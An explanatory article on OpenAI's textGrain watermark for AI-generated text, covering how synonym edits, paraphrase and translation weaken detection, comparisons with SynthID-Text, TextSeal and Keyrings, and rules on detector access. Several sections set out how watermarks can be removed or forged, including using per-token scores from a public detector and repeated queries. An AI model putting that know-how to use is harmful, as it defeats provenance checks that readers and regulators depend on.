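OpenAI tested how well textGrain survives editing by replacing words with synonyms in watermarked passages of 400 tokens (about 300 words). The detector found the watermark in 92% of the unedited passages, in 66% when 10% of the words were replaced, and in 17% when 25% were replaced. These figures appear in 樊, in Dolejš's *OpenAI zavede vodoznaky pro AI text, neprůstřelné však zdaleka nejsou* (2026), and in a Czech trade magazine article.

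Changing 75 words in a 300-word essay is usually enough to hide the watermark, but not to erase it. The detector still flags 17% of watermarked passages edited this heavily, well above the 1% of unmarked passages it flags by chance.

Dolejš's joke that the mark may not survive anyone who can use find-and-replace in Word overstates its weakness. Replacing a word that appears three times in a 300-word text changes 1% of the text, a tenth of the smallest change OpenAI tested.

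### Why one changed word spoils several scores

In textGrain, as in the earlier designs, an edit also affects the scores of the next few tokens, because their contexts include the changed token.

Suppose the context is four tokens long and ChatGPT wrote "and the evening was quiet so we walked home", with each word a single token. An editor changes "evening" to "night". The watermark didn't influence the choice of "night", so that word's score is random. The detector also rebuilds the wrong blocks, scores and columns for "was", "quiet", "so" and "we", because "night" is among the four tokens before each of them. "Walked" is the first word after the edit with an intact context. The edit has therefore spoiled five positions, whose scores now average 1 per token, as in unmarked text.

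*TextSeal2*, in which researchers at Meta present a rival watermark, takes a formula for this effect from *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026). If an editor replaces a share e of the tokens at random and the context has L tokens, a position stays intact with a probability of about

(1 − e)^(L+1),

because the token and all L tokens before it have to escape the edits.

| Context length | Intact positions, 10% replaced | Intact positions, 25% replaced |
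|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 81% | 56% |
| 3 tokens | 66% | 32% |
| 4 tokens | 59% | 24% |
| 10 tokens | 31% | 4% |

The four-token row is an illustration. SynthID-Text uses that length, but OpenAI's setting for textGrain may be different.

The rough calculation from the previous section converts these shares into detection rates. The detector finds about 92% of 400-token passages that average 1.20 per token. If 59% of the positions stay intact, the average falls to 1.12, right at the threshold, and the detector finds about half. If 24% stay intact, the average falls to 1.05 and the detector finds about 8%.

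OpenAI's measured rates of 66% and 17% are somewhat better than that. This may be partly because OpenAI counted words, while the formula counts tokens. Five tokens in a row span only about four words, so the intact shares would be closer to 66% and 32%, and the predicted detection rates closer to 58% and 14%. Passages also vary in signal strength, and the strongest can lose a lot of their signal and still test positive. Swapping in synonyms probably lowers detection, because a word with a good synonym tends to be one where the model had a real choice, so it carried more of the signal than a name or a number would. With this many unknowns, the test results can't show how long textGrain's context is.

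Longer texts can partly make up for editing. Because random variation grows only with the square root of length, a text that keeps 59% of its signal per token must be about three times as long (1/0.59²) to be as detectable as before. At 24%, it must be about 18 times as long. To detect the watermark as reliably as in an unedited 300-word essay, the detector would need roughly 900 words of lightly edited text or more than 5,000 words of heavily edited text.

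Each edit damages the signal only locally. The keyed numbers depend on the preceding tokens, not on a token's place in the document, so deleting a whole sentence spoils the scores of only the first four tokens after the gap. Likewise, a paragraph copied out of a long answer loses only the scores of its first few tokens. 樊 lists truncation, rewriting and translation among the causes of missed watermarks, but truncation weakens detection mainly by shortening the text.

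### A test outside OpenAI

*TextSeal2* tested its own version of textGrain, written from OpenAI's technical report, on 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. With a three-token context and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector found 91% of the unedited answers, 63% after 10% random substitution and 24% after 20%.

The drop is about as steep as in OpenAI's test, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Meta's test used shorter texts, a stricter threshold and random replacements instead of synonyms. It also set the entropy budget at half of the model's randomness, and OpenAI's settings may differ. Still, the test suggests that the fragility isn't specific to OpenAI's implementation. Two other watermarks in the test, which both mix Gumbel-max with fresh randomness, fell to between 64% and 66% at 10% substitution when set to leave about as much variety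 as textGrain.

Editing weakens a watermark more when it uses a longer context, and *TextSeal2* describes how to use this to estimate how heavily somebody edited a text. The provider combines several keys with contexts of different lengths, and the detector compares how much signal each key has left. When 12% of the tokens change, a key with a two-token context keeps about 68% of its signal, and a key with a ten-token context keeps about 25%.

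Pooled over 1,000 answers, this method estimated the edit rate at 11.6% when the true rate was 12%. For individual answers, the typical estimate was only 8.7%. The combination also made the watermark harder to detect after editing. With 12% of the tokens changed, the detector found 31% of the answers, compared with 58% when both keys used three tokens.

### Paraphrase and translation

When Meta's researchers had a small language model paraphrase the answers, detection of textGrain fell from 91% to 5%. No other watermark in that test exceeded 7%. *TextSeal2* calls this the expected result for watermarks that work token by token. The signal is only in the wording, which a paraphrase replaces. The remaining detections probably come from phrases that the paraphrasing model left unchanged.

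Translation is at least as destructive, because hardly any of the original tokens survive apart from names and numbers. Rijo writes that rewording or translating the text mostly removes the pattern. Aaronson thinks the main technical drawback of schemes like his is that such changes easily remove the mark.

Translation can also add a watermark. Suppose a Hungarian historian writes an article and has ChatGPT translate it into German under an account that textGrain covers. The translation carries a full-strength mark even though all the ideas are the historian's. If ChatGPT had written the Hungarian text and a human had translated it, the German version would carry no mark.

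樊 reports that Li sees watermarks at the level of meaning as one way forward. These would put the signal in a text's logic and structure instead of its individual words, so rewording the text would damage the signal less. Li also said the approach faces considerable technical difficulties. One is presumably that a text offers far fewer choices of structure than of words, which would leave less room for a signal.

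### Texts with more than one author

Many texts that people would want to check mix human and machine writing. The human passages dilute the signal but leave it intact in the machine-written parts. Suppose a student writes 800 tokens of an essay and pastes in 200 tokens from ChatGPT with an average score of 1.24 per token. The detector would catch the pasted text about 80% of the time if it were tested alone, but only about 20% of the time if the whole essay were tested.

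The examiner usually doesn't know which paragraph to test, and testing them all raises the risk of a false positive. *TextSeal2* includes a search procedure that tests overlapping stretches of several lengths and corrects for this risk by using a stricter threshold when there are more stretches. A 1,000-token essay with a shortest stretch of 50 tokens has about 80 stretches, so each has to pass at a false positive rate of about 0.0125% to keep the overall rate at 1%. Even if one stretch exactly matched the pasted paragraph, the detector would find it only about 30% of the time. That is a higher detection rate than testing the whole essay would give, but much lower than if the examiner knew which paragraph to test.

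Light polishing is even harder to detect. 樊 points out that if someone has ChatGPT improve a sentence or two, those sentences carry the watermark. But two sentences might have 50 tokens, which in a 400-token text would raise the chance of a positive result only from 1% to about 4%.

A positive result doesn't show how much of a text ChatGPT wrote either. A 400-token text with a total score of 448 could be watermarked throughout, with a weak average of 1.12 per token, or it could be half ChatGPT's at 1.24 and half a person's at 1. A heavily edited ChatGPT text can also have the same total. Li told 樊 that the watermark measures only the statistical relation between the words and the key, not the importance of an idea. It therefore can't distinguish a text that ChatGPT wrote from one that a person wrote and ChatGPT polished.

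### How much editing any detector can tolerate

Poor detection after editing could be the fault of the detector rather than the watermark. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee therefore asked at what point even the best possible detector would fail. They treated an edited or mixed text as a random blend in which each scored position is either still marked or behaves like unmarked text.

They then consider increasingly long texts in which conditions steadily worsen. In a text of n tokens, only a fraction n^(−p) is still marked, and the chance that the model picks anything but its most likely token shrinks as n^(−q). A larger p means heavier editing, and a larger q means more predictable text.

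With a fixed number of columns and an entropy budget that doesn't shrink, textGrain is detectable only if

p + q < 1/2.

Gumbel-max needs only

2p + q < 1,

which allows more editing whenever q is above zero.

A rough count shows where the two limits come from. The text has about n^(1−p) marked positions, and in textGrain each adds a surplus proportional to the uncertainty, n^(−q). The total surplus is therefore about n^(1−p−q), while the random variation in the total score grows as n^(1/2). The surplus outgrows the variation only if 1 − p − q > 1/2, which is the condition for textGrain.

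The Gumbel-max signal is more concentrated. Gumbel-max picks a very unlikely word only when the word's keyed number is extremely close to 1, within about n^(−q), so a detector can look at that narrow range alone. In unmarked text, about n^(1−q) tokens fall there by chance, give or take about n^((1−q)/2). The surplus is the same but the noise is much smaller, and comparing the exponents gives the condition 2p + q < 1.

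If p = q = 0.3, then p + q is 0.6, which is too high for textGrain, and 2p + q is 0.9, which is low enough for Gumbel-max. The table shows the ratio of surplus to random variation, without constant factors.

| Text length in tokens | Share still marked | textGrain | Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6.3% | 0.40 | 1.6 |
| 1 million | 1.6% | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 100 million | 0.4% | 0.16 | 2.5 |

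The ratio keeps falling for textGrain, so extra text doesn't help. It rises for Gumbel-max, but so slowly that making the text 10,000 times as long raises the ratio by little more than half.

Gumbel-max has this advantage only with a detector that concentrates on extreme values. If the detector simply adds up the scores, the limit for Gumbel-max is also p + q < 1/2.

### Columns, budgets and better tests

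Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee show that textGrain's narrower limit comes from its finite number of columns. With m columns, textGrain can raise a block's probability at most m-fold, so it can't reserve its unlikely words for the most extreme scores, as Gumbel-max does. A watermark that leaves more randomness gives a detector less evidence, but that doesn't explain the limit. As a counterexample, they construct a simple unbiased watermark that follows Gumbel-max part of the time and samples normally otherwise. It removes the same amount of entropy as textGrain, yet it remains detectable in a case where textGrain does not.

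This is convenient for OpenAI because, when the number of columns is fixed, there is no concentrated trace that a more complex detector could exploit, and simply adding up the scores detects the watermark up to the theoretical limit.

More columns would change that. If their number grows as n^s and the budget stays generous, the condition becomes

2p + 2q − min(s, q) < 1.

For p = q = 0.3, the watermark is detectable when s is above 0.2. The sum of scores would still miss it, because a few extreme values make little difference to a large total.

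Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee propose a different test for this case. It counts how many tokens score in the top half of the possible values, the top quarter, the top eighth and so on, and checks whether any count is surprisingly high. In an unmarked text of 400 tokens, about four should score in the top 1%. The test requires the same information as OpenAI's detector, and it doesn't require the budget or the amount of editing.

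The new test also has an advantage when the number of columns is fixed. If the edited share of a text stays the same as the text gets longer, both tests miss fewer marked texts, but the new test's miss rate falls as fast as possible, while the sum's falls more slowly. OpenAI could adopt such a test without changing the watermark. The result applies to long texts, though, and doesn't show how many more edited essays the new test would catch.

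The detection limits don't translate into a rate for a 300-word essay either, because p and q describe what happens as length increases and an essay has one length. If 24% of the positions in a 400-token text are intact, p is 0.24. With the same 24% intact in 4,000 tokens, p is 0.17, although the editing is just as heavy. The theory also leaves out constant factors, which can easily matter more than the exponents at 400 tokens. It therefore gives no reason to expect that Gumbel-max would have done better in OpenAI's synonym test. The Meta experiment, which used 200-token answers, is better evidence on that point. In that experiment, textGrain held up about as well as the two watermarks based on Gumbel-max.

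### Forged marks

Someone could also forge a watermark to make a text look like the work of a company's model when it isn't, either to discredit an author or to blame the company for harmful text. The secret key is the main protection against forgery, but *TextSeal2* warns that determined adversaries can in principle forge watermarks as well as remove them, and advises combining watermarks with other evidence of origin.

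A watermark that survives a few changed words also survives when those words reverse the meaning of a sentence. The detector may then correctly find OpenAI's mark in a statement that no OpenAI model made. Making the watermark more robust would worsen this problem, because the mark would be easier to detect after tampering as well as after honest editing.

Some designs use two keys to make forgery easier to expose. The provider publishes one so that anyone can run a basic test, and keeps the other secret. A forger who works from the published key can imitate only that part of the signal, so the provider can detect the forgery by checking for the rest with the secret key. However, the published key gives attackers a target, and its test is weaker. In Meta's experiments, that test detected 67% of unedited 200-token answers, compared with about 90% for both keys together.

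## Effects on the quality and variety of answers, and how rival watermarks compare

An invisible text watermark could still make prose clumsier or introduce more mistakes. OpenAI ran benchmark tests on its Astra model and reported no meaningful loss of quality. That result can only rule out losses large enough for the tests to detect.

For *TextSeal2*, Meta's researchers had Qwen3.5-9B answer 100 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, 16 times each. The model got 71.1% right without a watermark and 69.3% right with Meta's version of textGrain. The gap could be chance, but 1,600 answers are too few to rule out a real loss of three points. All six watermarked runs scored below the unwatermarked one, but Meta compared them all with the same unwatermarked run, so an unusually high score on that run could explain the pattern.

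Meta also tested the word choices directly. A watermark that pushed a model toward unlikely words would raise the average surprise of its words above the entropy of the distributions they came from. Over 480 answers, each with a new key, textGrain was indistinguishable from ordinary sampling on this test. The same test detected a sampler with a known fault that added only about 0.012 natural-log units of surprise per token.

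*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which presents an earlier watermark from Meta, reports that 6,000 side-by-side human comparisons in five languages also showed no perceptible difference in quality. If the comparisons were independent, that is enough to detect an overall preference of about 51.3% to 48.7%, though a somewhat larger preference in just one language could be missed. Anthropic says its internal tests found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text, but it published no figures with that statement.

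### What an unbiased watermark guarantees

An unbiased watermark preserves the probability of a whole answer, averaged over keys, if the program turns the watermark off whenever a context repeats. In Meta's tests, a context appeared for the second time at 2.3% of positions in long prose answers and 11% in code. In long reasoning traces, 16% to 34% of positions repeated an earlier context.

With that precaution, every complete answer keeps its probability, so the average of any score that depends on one answer also stays the same. The score could measure accuracy, readability or how well the answer suits a particular editor's taste.

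The method requires good random numbers. A rare word is chosen only when its number is very close to 1, but the original TextSeal drew its keyed numbers from only 8,191 possible values, none of them very close to 1. The model therefore wrote rare words slightly less often than it should have. The effect was tiny on average but about 40 times as large at the 0.9% of positions with more than 100 candidate words. Meta fixed this in TextSeal2 by using finer random numbers.

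The guarantee doesn't extend to several answers made with the same key. Suppose a model gives the right year for an event a probability of 60% and a wrong year 40%. With two columns and an entropy budget of 13%, textGrain could raise the right year to 80% in one column and lower it to 40% in the other. The average is still 60%. But if someone asks 11 times, and each answer leads up to the date in the same words, all 11 use the same column. A majority vote among them would be right about 75% of the time without the watermark and only about 62% with it, because most of the answers tend to give the wrong year when they use the second column.

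People who ask a model the same question several times and trust the answer it repeats therefore have less reason for that trust than they would with fresh randomness. The lack of fresh randomness is also a problem for anyone who wants varied output, such as a company that generates thousands of practice questions from one prompt.

Meta measured variety with Self-BLEU, a score based on how many short word sequences two answers to the same question share. Identical answers score 100, and lower scores mean more variety. On the AIME problems, the average rose only slightly, from 44.8 without a watermark to 45.8 with textGrain, even though Meta had let the watermark use up half of the model's randomness. Mathematical solutions leave little freedom of wording, so the loss of variety could be larger in creative writing.

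### The second-best word

In August 2026, Anthropic illustrated its explanation of its watermark with the sentence "The weather today was cold and…", where the next word could be "overcast" or "grey". The watermark makes use of such choices. Many people replied that the choice matters. The technology writer John Gruber, in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), called it unacceptable for a tool to sacrifice "an iota of clarity" or quality to hide clues about a text's origin. Gruber got a lot of pushback, much of it about how one would measure or define quality, according to Keyvan's *AI text watermarking and quality loss* (2026).

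The blogger Sean Goedecke thinks such complaints rest on a misunderstanding. In *AI text watermarking is not a big deal*, he supposes that Claude would write "overcast" 80% of the time and "grey" 20% of the time. With a watermark, it would still write each word equally often as before, but critics imagine that the watermark replaces "overcast" with "grey". Aaronson makes a similar point about whole texts. Nearly every answer was already one sample from an enormous number of possible answers of about equal quality, which leaves plenty of room to steer among them.

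This answers the complaint in its usual form. A word Claude would almost never use, such as Anthropic's example "nubilous", stays just as rare.

But Goedecke's 20% is an average over keys, and a user's text is generated with only the key the company has chosen. In textGrain's terms, one column might give "grey" a probability of 10% and another 30%, which uses up only about 6% of the randomness. Suppose a novelist prefers "grey" and asks for the sentence up to five times, hoping to get it.

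| Sampling method | Chance of "grey" in one attempt, averaged over keys | Chance of "grey" at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 20% | 67% |
| textGrain, 10% or 30% depending on the column | 20% | 62% |
| textGrain, 0% or 40% depending on the column | 20% | 46% |
| Gumbel-max | 20% | 20% |

A single answer is as good with the watermark as without it. But people who generate several drafts and keep the best benefit less from the extra drafts, and much less if the watermark is strong.

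A writer could also object to the randomness. A model that always picked the most likely word would write "overcast" every time, and a watermark could not influence that choice. Developers can come close to this by lowering the temperature, if the provider allows it. A provider that has to mark its text has a reason to discourage low temperatures, because they weaken the watermark. So far this is only a concern about incentives, as neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said it will restrict temperature for that reason.

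### How the rivals keep answers varied

The main rivals of textGrain are all unbiased, so they compete on variety, detection and speed. Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, whose tournament draws new candidates for every word, so two people who ask Claude the same question get different candidates and usually different answers.

TextSeal, from May 2026, adds a second key to Gumbel-max. For each token, the program flips a coin to choose the key. After "The evening was", one key might produce "quiet" and the other "long", so the sentence can continue in two ways instead of one. With the six probabilities from the earlier example, two answers would differ at this word about 41% of the time, compared with 81% without a watermark and never with plain Gumbel-max.

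The coin flip makes detection harder. The detector can't determine which key produced a word, so it averages the scores from both. Only one of the two scores carries a signal, so averaging halves the signal but reduces the random variation only by a factor of √2. Detecting TextSeal therefore takes about twice as much text as detecting a watermark without the coin flip.

TextSeal2, from October, uses both keys for every word. It converts each key's number for a word into a value from a bell curve and combines the two values into one, G. It then mixes in fresh noise η, which also follows a bell curve:

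ρ × G + √(1 − ρ²) × η.

The program turns the result back into a number between 0 and 1 and uses the Gumbel-max rule to choose the word. The two weights keep the spread of the bell curve the same for any ρ, so the watermark stays unbiased. At ρ = 0 there is no watermark, and at ρ = 1 the keys fully determine the number. A ρ of about 0.81 removes roughly half of the entropy, the same share as a textGrain budget of β = 0.5. The mixing formula comes from AutoMark, a watermark by Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev. Meta extended it to merge several keys without weakening detection.

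Mistral's Keyrings, from December, gets its variety mostly by changing keys between requests. The company keeps several sets of keys, or keyrings, and secretly picks one at random for each request. With 16 keyrings, two requests have a 1 in 16 chance of using the same one. Mistral can also add noise, as TextSeal2 does, which increases variety but makes the watermark somewhat harder to detect.

This looks like an efficient way to add variety. A detector that tried 16 keyrings would have to cut the permitted false positive rate for each to a sixteenth, but by Aaronson's bound, the length of text needed grows only with the logarithm of one over that rate. Starting from a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would need about 40% more text, whereas TextSeal's coin flip doubles the amount needed.

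### Meta's test against textGrain

Meta compared the watermarks on answers to questions from the online forum Explain Like I'm Five. For the main test, Qwen3.5-9B wrote 3,000 answers with each setting, and Meta ran the detectors on the first 200 tokens of each answer. Meta used unmarked answers to set each detector's threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%. Stronger settings make any watermark easier to detect but make the answers less varied, so Meta compared detection rates at equal variety, as measured by Self-BLEU.

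The table gives Meta's detection rates, except for Keyrings, which Meta didn't test. The figures for computing overhead come from different machines and models, so they are only a rough guide.

| Watermark | Unchanged probabilities | Source of variety when a prompt is repeated | Detection rate | Cost in serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| textGrain | Yes, averaged over keys | Random draw within the chosen column | 89% | 1–3 milliseconds per token in Meta's version |
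| SynthID-Text, the basis of Claude's watermark | Yes, averaged over keys | New candidates for every token | 89% | 0.57% more time per token on Gemma 7B |
| TextSeal | Yes, averaged over keys | Coin flip between two keys | 81% | At most 0.3% more sampling time |
| TextSeal2 | Yes, averaged over keys | Fresh noise for every token | 91% | At most 0.9% more time per token |
| Keyrings | Yes, averaged over keys | New keyring for every request, optional noise | 91–95% in Mistral's test, on 256 tokens | Close to unwatermarked generation, according to Mistral |

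The margins of error for textGrain, SynthID-Text and TextSeal2 are two to four points, so those three are effectively tied. TextSeal is clearly behind, as expected from the coin-flip argument.

The gap between textGrain and TextSeal2 is a little wider on shorter answers, but which one leads depends on the model. On the first 100 tokens, TextSeal2's detection rate was 11 points higher than textGrain's with Llama-3.1-8B and one point higher with Qwen3.5-9B, but five points lower with Qwen3.5-27B, the largest of the three. The ranking also depends on the measure of variety. When Meta counted distinct four-token sequences instead of using Self-BLEU, textGrain was slightly ahead on Qwen3.5-9B, 66% to 62%.

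Improving the detector mattered more than the choice between these watermarks. Meta gave extra weight to words at high-entropy positions, which it identified using a language model. This raised the detection rate for textGrain on Qwen3.5-27B from 71% to 84% at 200 tokens. OpenAI could do the same without changing how ChatGPT writes, but its detector would need to run a language model as well as look up keyed scores.

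Meta detected textGrain less often in program code than the other watermarks, apart from TextSeal. On 500 Python exercises, with a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 46% of textGrain's answers at 256 tokens, 50% of SynthID-Text's and 55% of TextSeal2's. With 500 answers each, the four-point gap to SynthID-Text could be chance. The nine-point gap to TextSeal2 probably isn't, but TextSeal2 may have achieved it by making programs more similar, since Meta didn't measure variety on code.

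### Faster generation

Companies often speed up a language model with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. The large model keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects, or a little further with better checking rules, and then adds a token of its own. In Meta's test, the small model drafted eight tokens at a time and each round produced 2.74 tokens on average.

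The token that the large model adds is hard to watermark because the drafts have already used the keyed numbers, and reusing them would bias the replacement. The simplest fix is a second key for that token, but these tokens made up over a third of the text, and the detector can't identify them. The detection rate at 200 tokens fell to 67% for textGrain and 50% for SynthID-Text.

OpenAI's technical report describes its own method, in which the large model checks the drafts against the watermarked probabilities instead of the original ones. This brought textGrain back to 84% but cut output by about 5%, to 2.61 tokens per round. TextSeal2 reached 89% without slowing down. It reuses only the part of the keyed randomness that the drafts left untouched, which is still as random as new numbers. Its five-point lead over OpenAI's method is within the margin of error, so its clearer advantage is speed.

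All of these watermarks are hard to detect in solutions to the AIME mathematics problems. With OpenAI's method and a false positive rate of 0.1%, Meta detected textGrain in 8% of solutions after 512 tokens and in 38% after 2,048. It detected TextSeal2 in 11% and 41%. The differences between the two watermarks are small compared with the gap between either one's results here and its results on everyday questions.

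textGrain also has to solve its table of blocks and columns for every token. It can't start until the model has computed the next-token distribution, and the model can't go on to the next token until it has finished. In Meta's version, this took 1 to 3 milliseconds, or 2% to 6% of the 50 milliseconds that Qwen3.5-9B needed per token. Adjusting the table to meet the entropy budget exactly took up to 4 milliseconds. A stripped-down version without that adjustment took 0.2 to 0.4. OpenAI's engineers have probably made their program faster than Meta's first attempt, but TextSeal2 needs only about 0.02 milliseconds for the same stage, so it would be hard to catch up completely.

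### Mistral's test

Mistral published Keyrings and a detector called TextOrca on 2 December 2026, the day the Act's grace period ended. According to Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*, marking is on by default in its assistant, Vibe, and optional for API customers, an arrangement much like OpenAI's for developers.

Mistral compared watermarks on 256-token texts from a model it calls ML4, with a target false positive rate of 0.1%. It allowed each watermark to raise Self-BLEU by up to about 3.3 points over unwatermarked text. Keyrings reached detection rates of 91% to 95%, outperforming textGrain, SynthID-Text and TextSeal2. It also outperformed them on Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-27B. Mistral found no significant difference in quality, including on tasks where the model works as an agent.

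Part of Keyrings' lead may come from the detector. TextOrca, which weights tokens by their probability, found more marked answers than Meta's own detector did in the same TextSeal output. Mistral scored TextSeal2 with both detectors and still found Keyrings ahead, so the choice of detector is less of a concern in the comparison with TextSeal2 than in the one with textGrain.

Equal Self-BLEU doesn't guarantee equal variety either. Suppose unmarked answers score 20 on average. One watermark might make one pair of answers in 24 identical and leave the rest unchanged, while another makes every pair slightly more alike. Both could raise the average by about 3.3 points. If 30 students gave a chatbot the same prompt, the first watermark would produce around 18 pairs of identical essays, and the second would produce none. A design that varies its keys between requests is closer to the first case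 than textGrain is, though Mistral's use of several keys per keyring and optional noise should make exact copies less common.

### Did textGrain "match or exceed" its rivals?

OpenAI said that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other approaches it tested, and Slashdot, quoting The Verge, names SynthID as one of them. Meta's figures support OpenAI's claim about SynthID. textGrain and SynthID were level in ordinary generation, and textGrain was ahead with speculative decoding, whichever method it used. textGrain also beat the original TextSeal in ordinary generation. Meta's figures are better evidence than OpenAI's own statement because Meta had no obvious reason to favor a competitor.

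Each company's headline figure is a poor basis for comparing the watermarks, because detection rates depend heavily on test conditions. OpenAI reported 80% for 200-token psychology passages, while Mistral reported 91% to 95% and allowed a tenth as many false positives. Meta got 89% for textGrain itself at Mistral's stricter false-positive rate, probably because it used a smaller model with more entropy, different questions and perhaps a larger entropy budget. When Meta lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7, its detection rate for textGrain at 200 tokens fell from 91% to 55%, a much larger gap than any between the leading watermarks in ordinary generation.

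OpenAI made its statement before Meta published TextSeal2 and Mistral published Keyrings, so it can't cover either. In ordinary generation, textGrain's detection is about as good as TextSeal2's, but textGrain is slower. Keyrings may be better still, but only Mistral has compared the two. Each rival also did best in tests run by its own maker, and Meta had to choose textGrain's numbers of blocks and columns itself because OpenAI's report doesn't specify them. OpenAI could settle much of this by releasing its code and settings, so that someone without a competing watermark could test all the designs on the same model.

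## Who may check a text, and what a result shows

Most people who receive a text from ChatGPT cannot test it for textGrain. OpenAI accepts applications to use its detector only from researchers and expert organisations, and decides on them case by case. It keeps the tool off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives", as Rijo quotes the company.

An approved user learns only whether the detector found an OpenAI watermark. The tool doesn't reveal who generated the text, or the prompt or conversation it came from. A newspaper that tests a leaked memo could learn that an OpenAI model probably produced some of the wording, but not who asked for it.

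Anyone can check images and audio, however, by uploading a file to OpenAI's Verify page, which looks for OpenAI's signed metadata or a SynthID watermark. OpenAI's warnings about the results would apply equally well to text. A detected signal doesn't show who made the file or whether its content is accurate, and a missing one may only mean that editing removed it or that an audio clip was too short.

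The error rate is a likelier reason than these limits for OpenAI to treat text differently. Signed metadata should almost never produce a false positive, because a forger would need the signing key. OpenAI's published tests of textGrain, by contrast, allow one unmarked passage in 100 to test positive. Anthropic similarly offers a free public checker for the signed metadata in Claude's files but requires people to apply for its text detector.

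Anthropic is more specific than OpenAI about who qualifies. It lists regulators and law enforcement, media and fact-checkers, educational organisations, independent researchers and EU civil society groups as examples, plus selected companies that need to check their own Claude output. It isn't clear whether OpenAI's "expert organizations" include a university's examination office. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, says a newsroom might get access if it meets OpenAI's criteria.

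### What EU rules require

The AI Act requires generated text to be detectable but doesn't specify by whom. An earlier draft of the Code of Practice, quoted by PYMNTS, would have given "users and other interested parties" a free detector with confidence scores. The final Code instead reserves watermark detection in free-form text for specialists, according to a summary by the law firm PLMJ, *Code of Conduct on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026).

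Another law firm's summary, Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), lists the groups that must always get free access without volume limits. They include regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society groups. Schools and employers are not on the list.

It isn't obvious how this guarantee fits with the restriction to specialists. A fact-checking group probably satisfies both provisions. A local newspaper counts as media, but OpenAI could argue that nobody there is a specialist.

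OpenAI therefore has to let some outsiders test text, but these rules don't clearly give ordinary readers that right. Signatories must also make results understandable and help people interpret them, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The European Commission's May study counts correct interpretation as part of accessibility. By that standard, a detector open to everyone would rate poorly on accessibility if many users took a positive result as proof of cheating.

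### Arguments for and against public access

*Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) states the basic complaint in its title. The EU rule is supposed to protect people who read AI-generated text, but they learn nothing from a watermark they can't test for. A reader in Dublin who wonders whether AI wrote an article has to hope that someone with access tests it and publishes the result.

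Restricted access also requires people to trust OpenAI. If the detector reports a watermark in a student's essay, the student can't rerun the test or try it on essays written before ChatGPT existed. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) argues that if the detection method were public, people wouldn't have to trust providers not to certify false positives. They would still have to trust providers not to give selected customers unmarked text for ghostwriting, which a public detector couldn't identify.

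One argument against public access is that it could lead to many false accusations. If people ran a million texts without the watermark through a detector with a false positive rate of 1%, about 10,000 would test positive. Approved researchers will run fewer tests and should have a better understanding of what the results mean.

A public detector would also help people remove the watermark. Li told 樊 that attackers could submit a text repeatedly, rewriting it each time, until the detector no longer found the mark. Li said that if OpenAI widens access, it must limit who can use the detector and how often, and provide rules for interpreting the results. A public detector might help people forge the mark, too.

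### How much a public detector helps attackers

Georgios Milis and colleagues at Meta and the University of Maryland measured the last two risks in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*. They had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer 1,000 questions with several watermarks, then tried to remove the marks. They also tried to forge each mark in 1,000 answers written by people. The table gives the success rates for a version of Gumbel-max with two keys, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

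| What the attacker sees | Removal by paraphrasing | Removal by editing 10% of words | Forgery by editing 10% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82% | 7% | 0.1% |
| A yes-or-no verdict | 93% | 8% | 0.1% |
| The score of every token | 99.5% | 98% | 48% |

A yes-or-no verdict helps attackers remove the watermark, as Li warned, but only modestly, because paraphrasing usually works without feedback. It also lets them stop as soon as the verdict changes, which keeps the text closer to the original. Each attempt uses a query, so limiting queries would make this harder.

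Token scores help an attacker far more, because the attacker can see exactly which words to change. A p-value would help almost as much, because the attacker could work out a word's score by comparing the p-values with and without that word.

At OpenAI's error rate, a forger could fool even a yes-or-no detector by submitting different unmarked versions of a text until one tested positive by chance. This would take about 100 attempts on average at a false positive rate of 1%, or about 1,000 at 0.1%. OpenAI would probably need both a stricter threshold and a query limit before it could open the detector to everyone.

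Milis and colleagues propose publishing one of TextSeal's two keys. A coin flip picks the key for each token, so an untouched text should score about equally well under both. Someone who edits a text with the help of the public detector mainly changes its public scores. The provider can test for this imbalance:

1. It subtracts each token's private score from its public score and adds up the differences.
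2. It flips the signs of the differences at random and adds them up again, many times over.
3. If the real total is higher than almost all the random ones, somebody probably forged the mark. If it is lower than almost all of them, somebody probably tried to remove it.

This test caught most forgeries by attackers who ignored it. Attackers who planned for it used the public token scores and edited 20% of the words, which got up to 45% of their forgeries past both the full watermark test and the imbalance test. The researchers call the provider's risk "real but bounded", which seems to understate the risk for a detector that shows token scores. A detector that gives only verdicts looks much safer. OpenAI couldn't simply copy this design, though, because textGrain would need a second key.

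A digital signature hidden in the text would avoid the forgery problem. In the design by Fairoze et al., anyone can check the signature but only the provider can create it, and false positives practically never occur. However, the check works only if the signature survives in the text, and even light editing can destroy it.

*DHMark* (2026) describes another approach, PVMark, in which the provider keeps its key secret but proves mathematically that it ran the detector correctly. This would help a student who doubts the result OpenAI reports, although OpenAI would still decide whose texts to test.

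### How often a positive result is right

Suppose a university tests 1,000 essays with a detector that finds 95% of watermarked texts and has a false positive rate of 1%. Both rates are OpenAI's figures for unedited 400-token psychology passages. If 100 of the essays carry the watermark, the detector should find 95 of them and wrongly flag 9 of the other 900. About 91% of the positive results would then be correct.

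If only 10 essays carry the watermark, the detector should find about 10 and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 990. A positive result is then right only about half the time, even though the detector is as accurate as before.

Odds make the calculation shorter:

odds after a positive result = odds before × detection rate / false positive rate.

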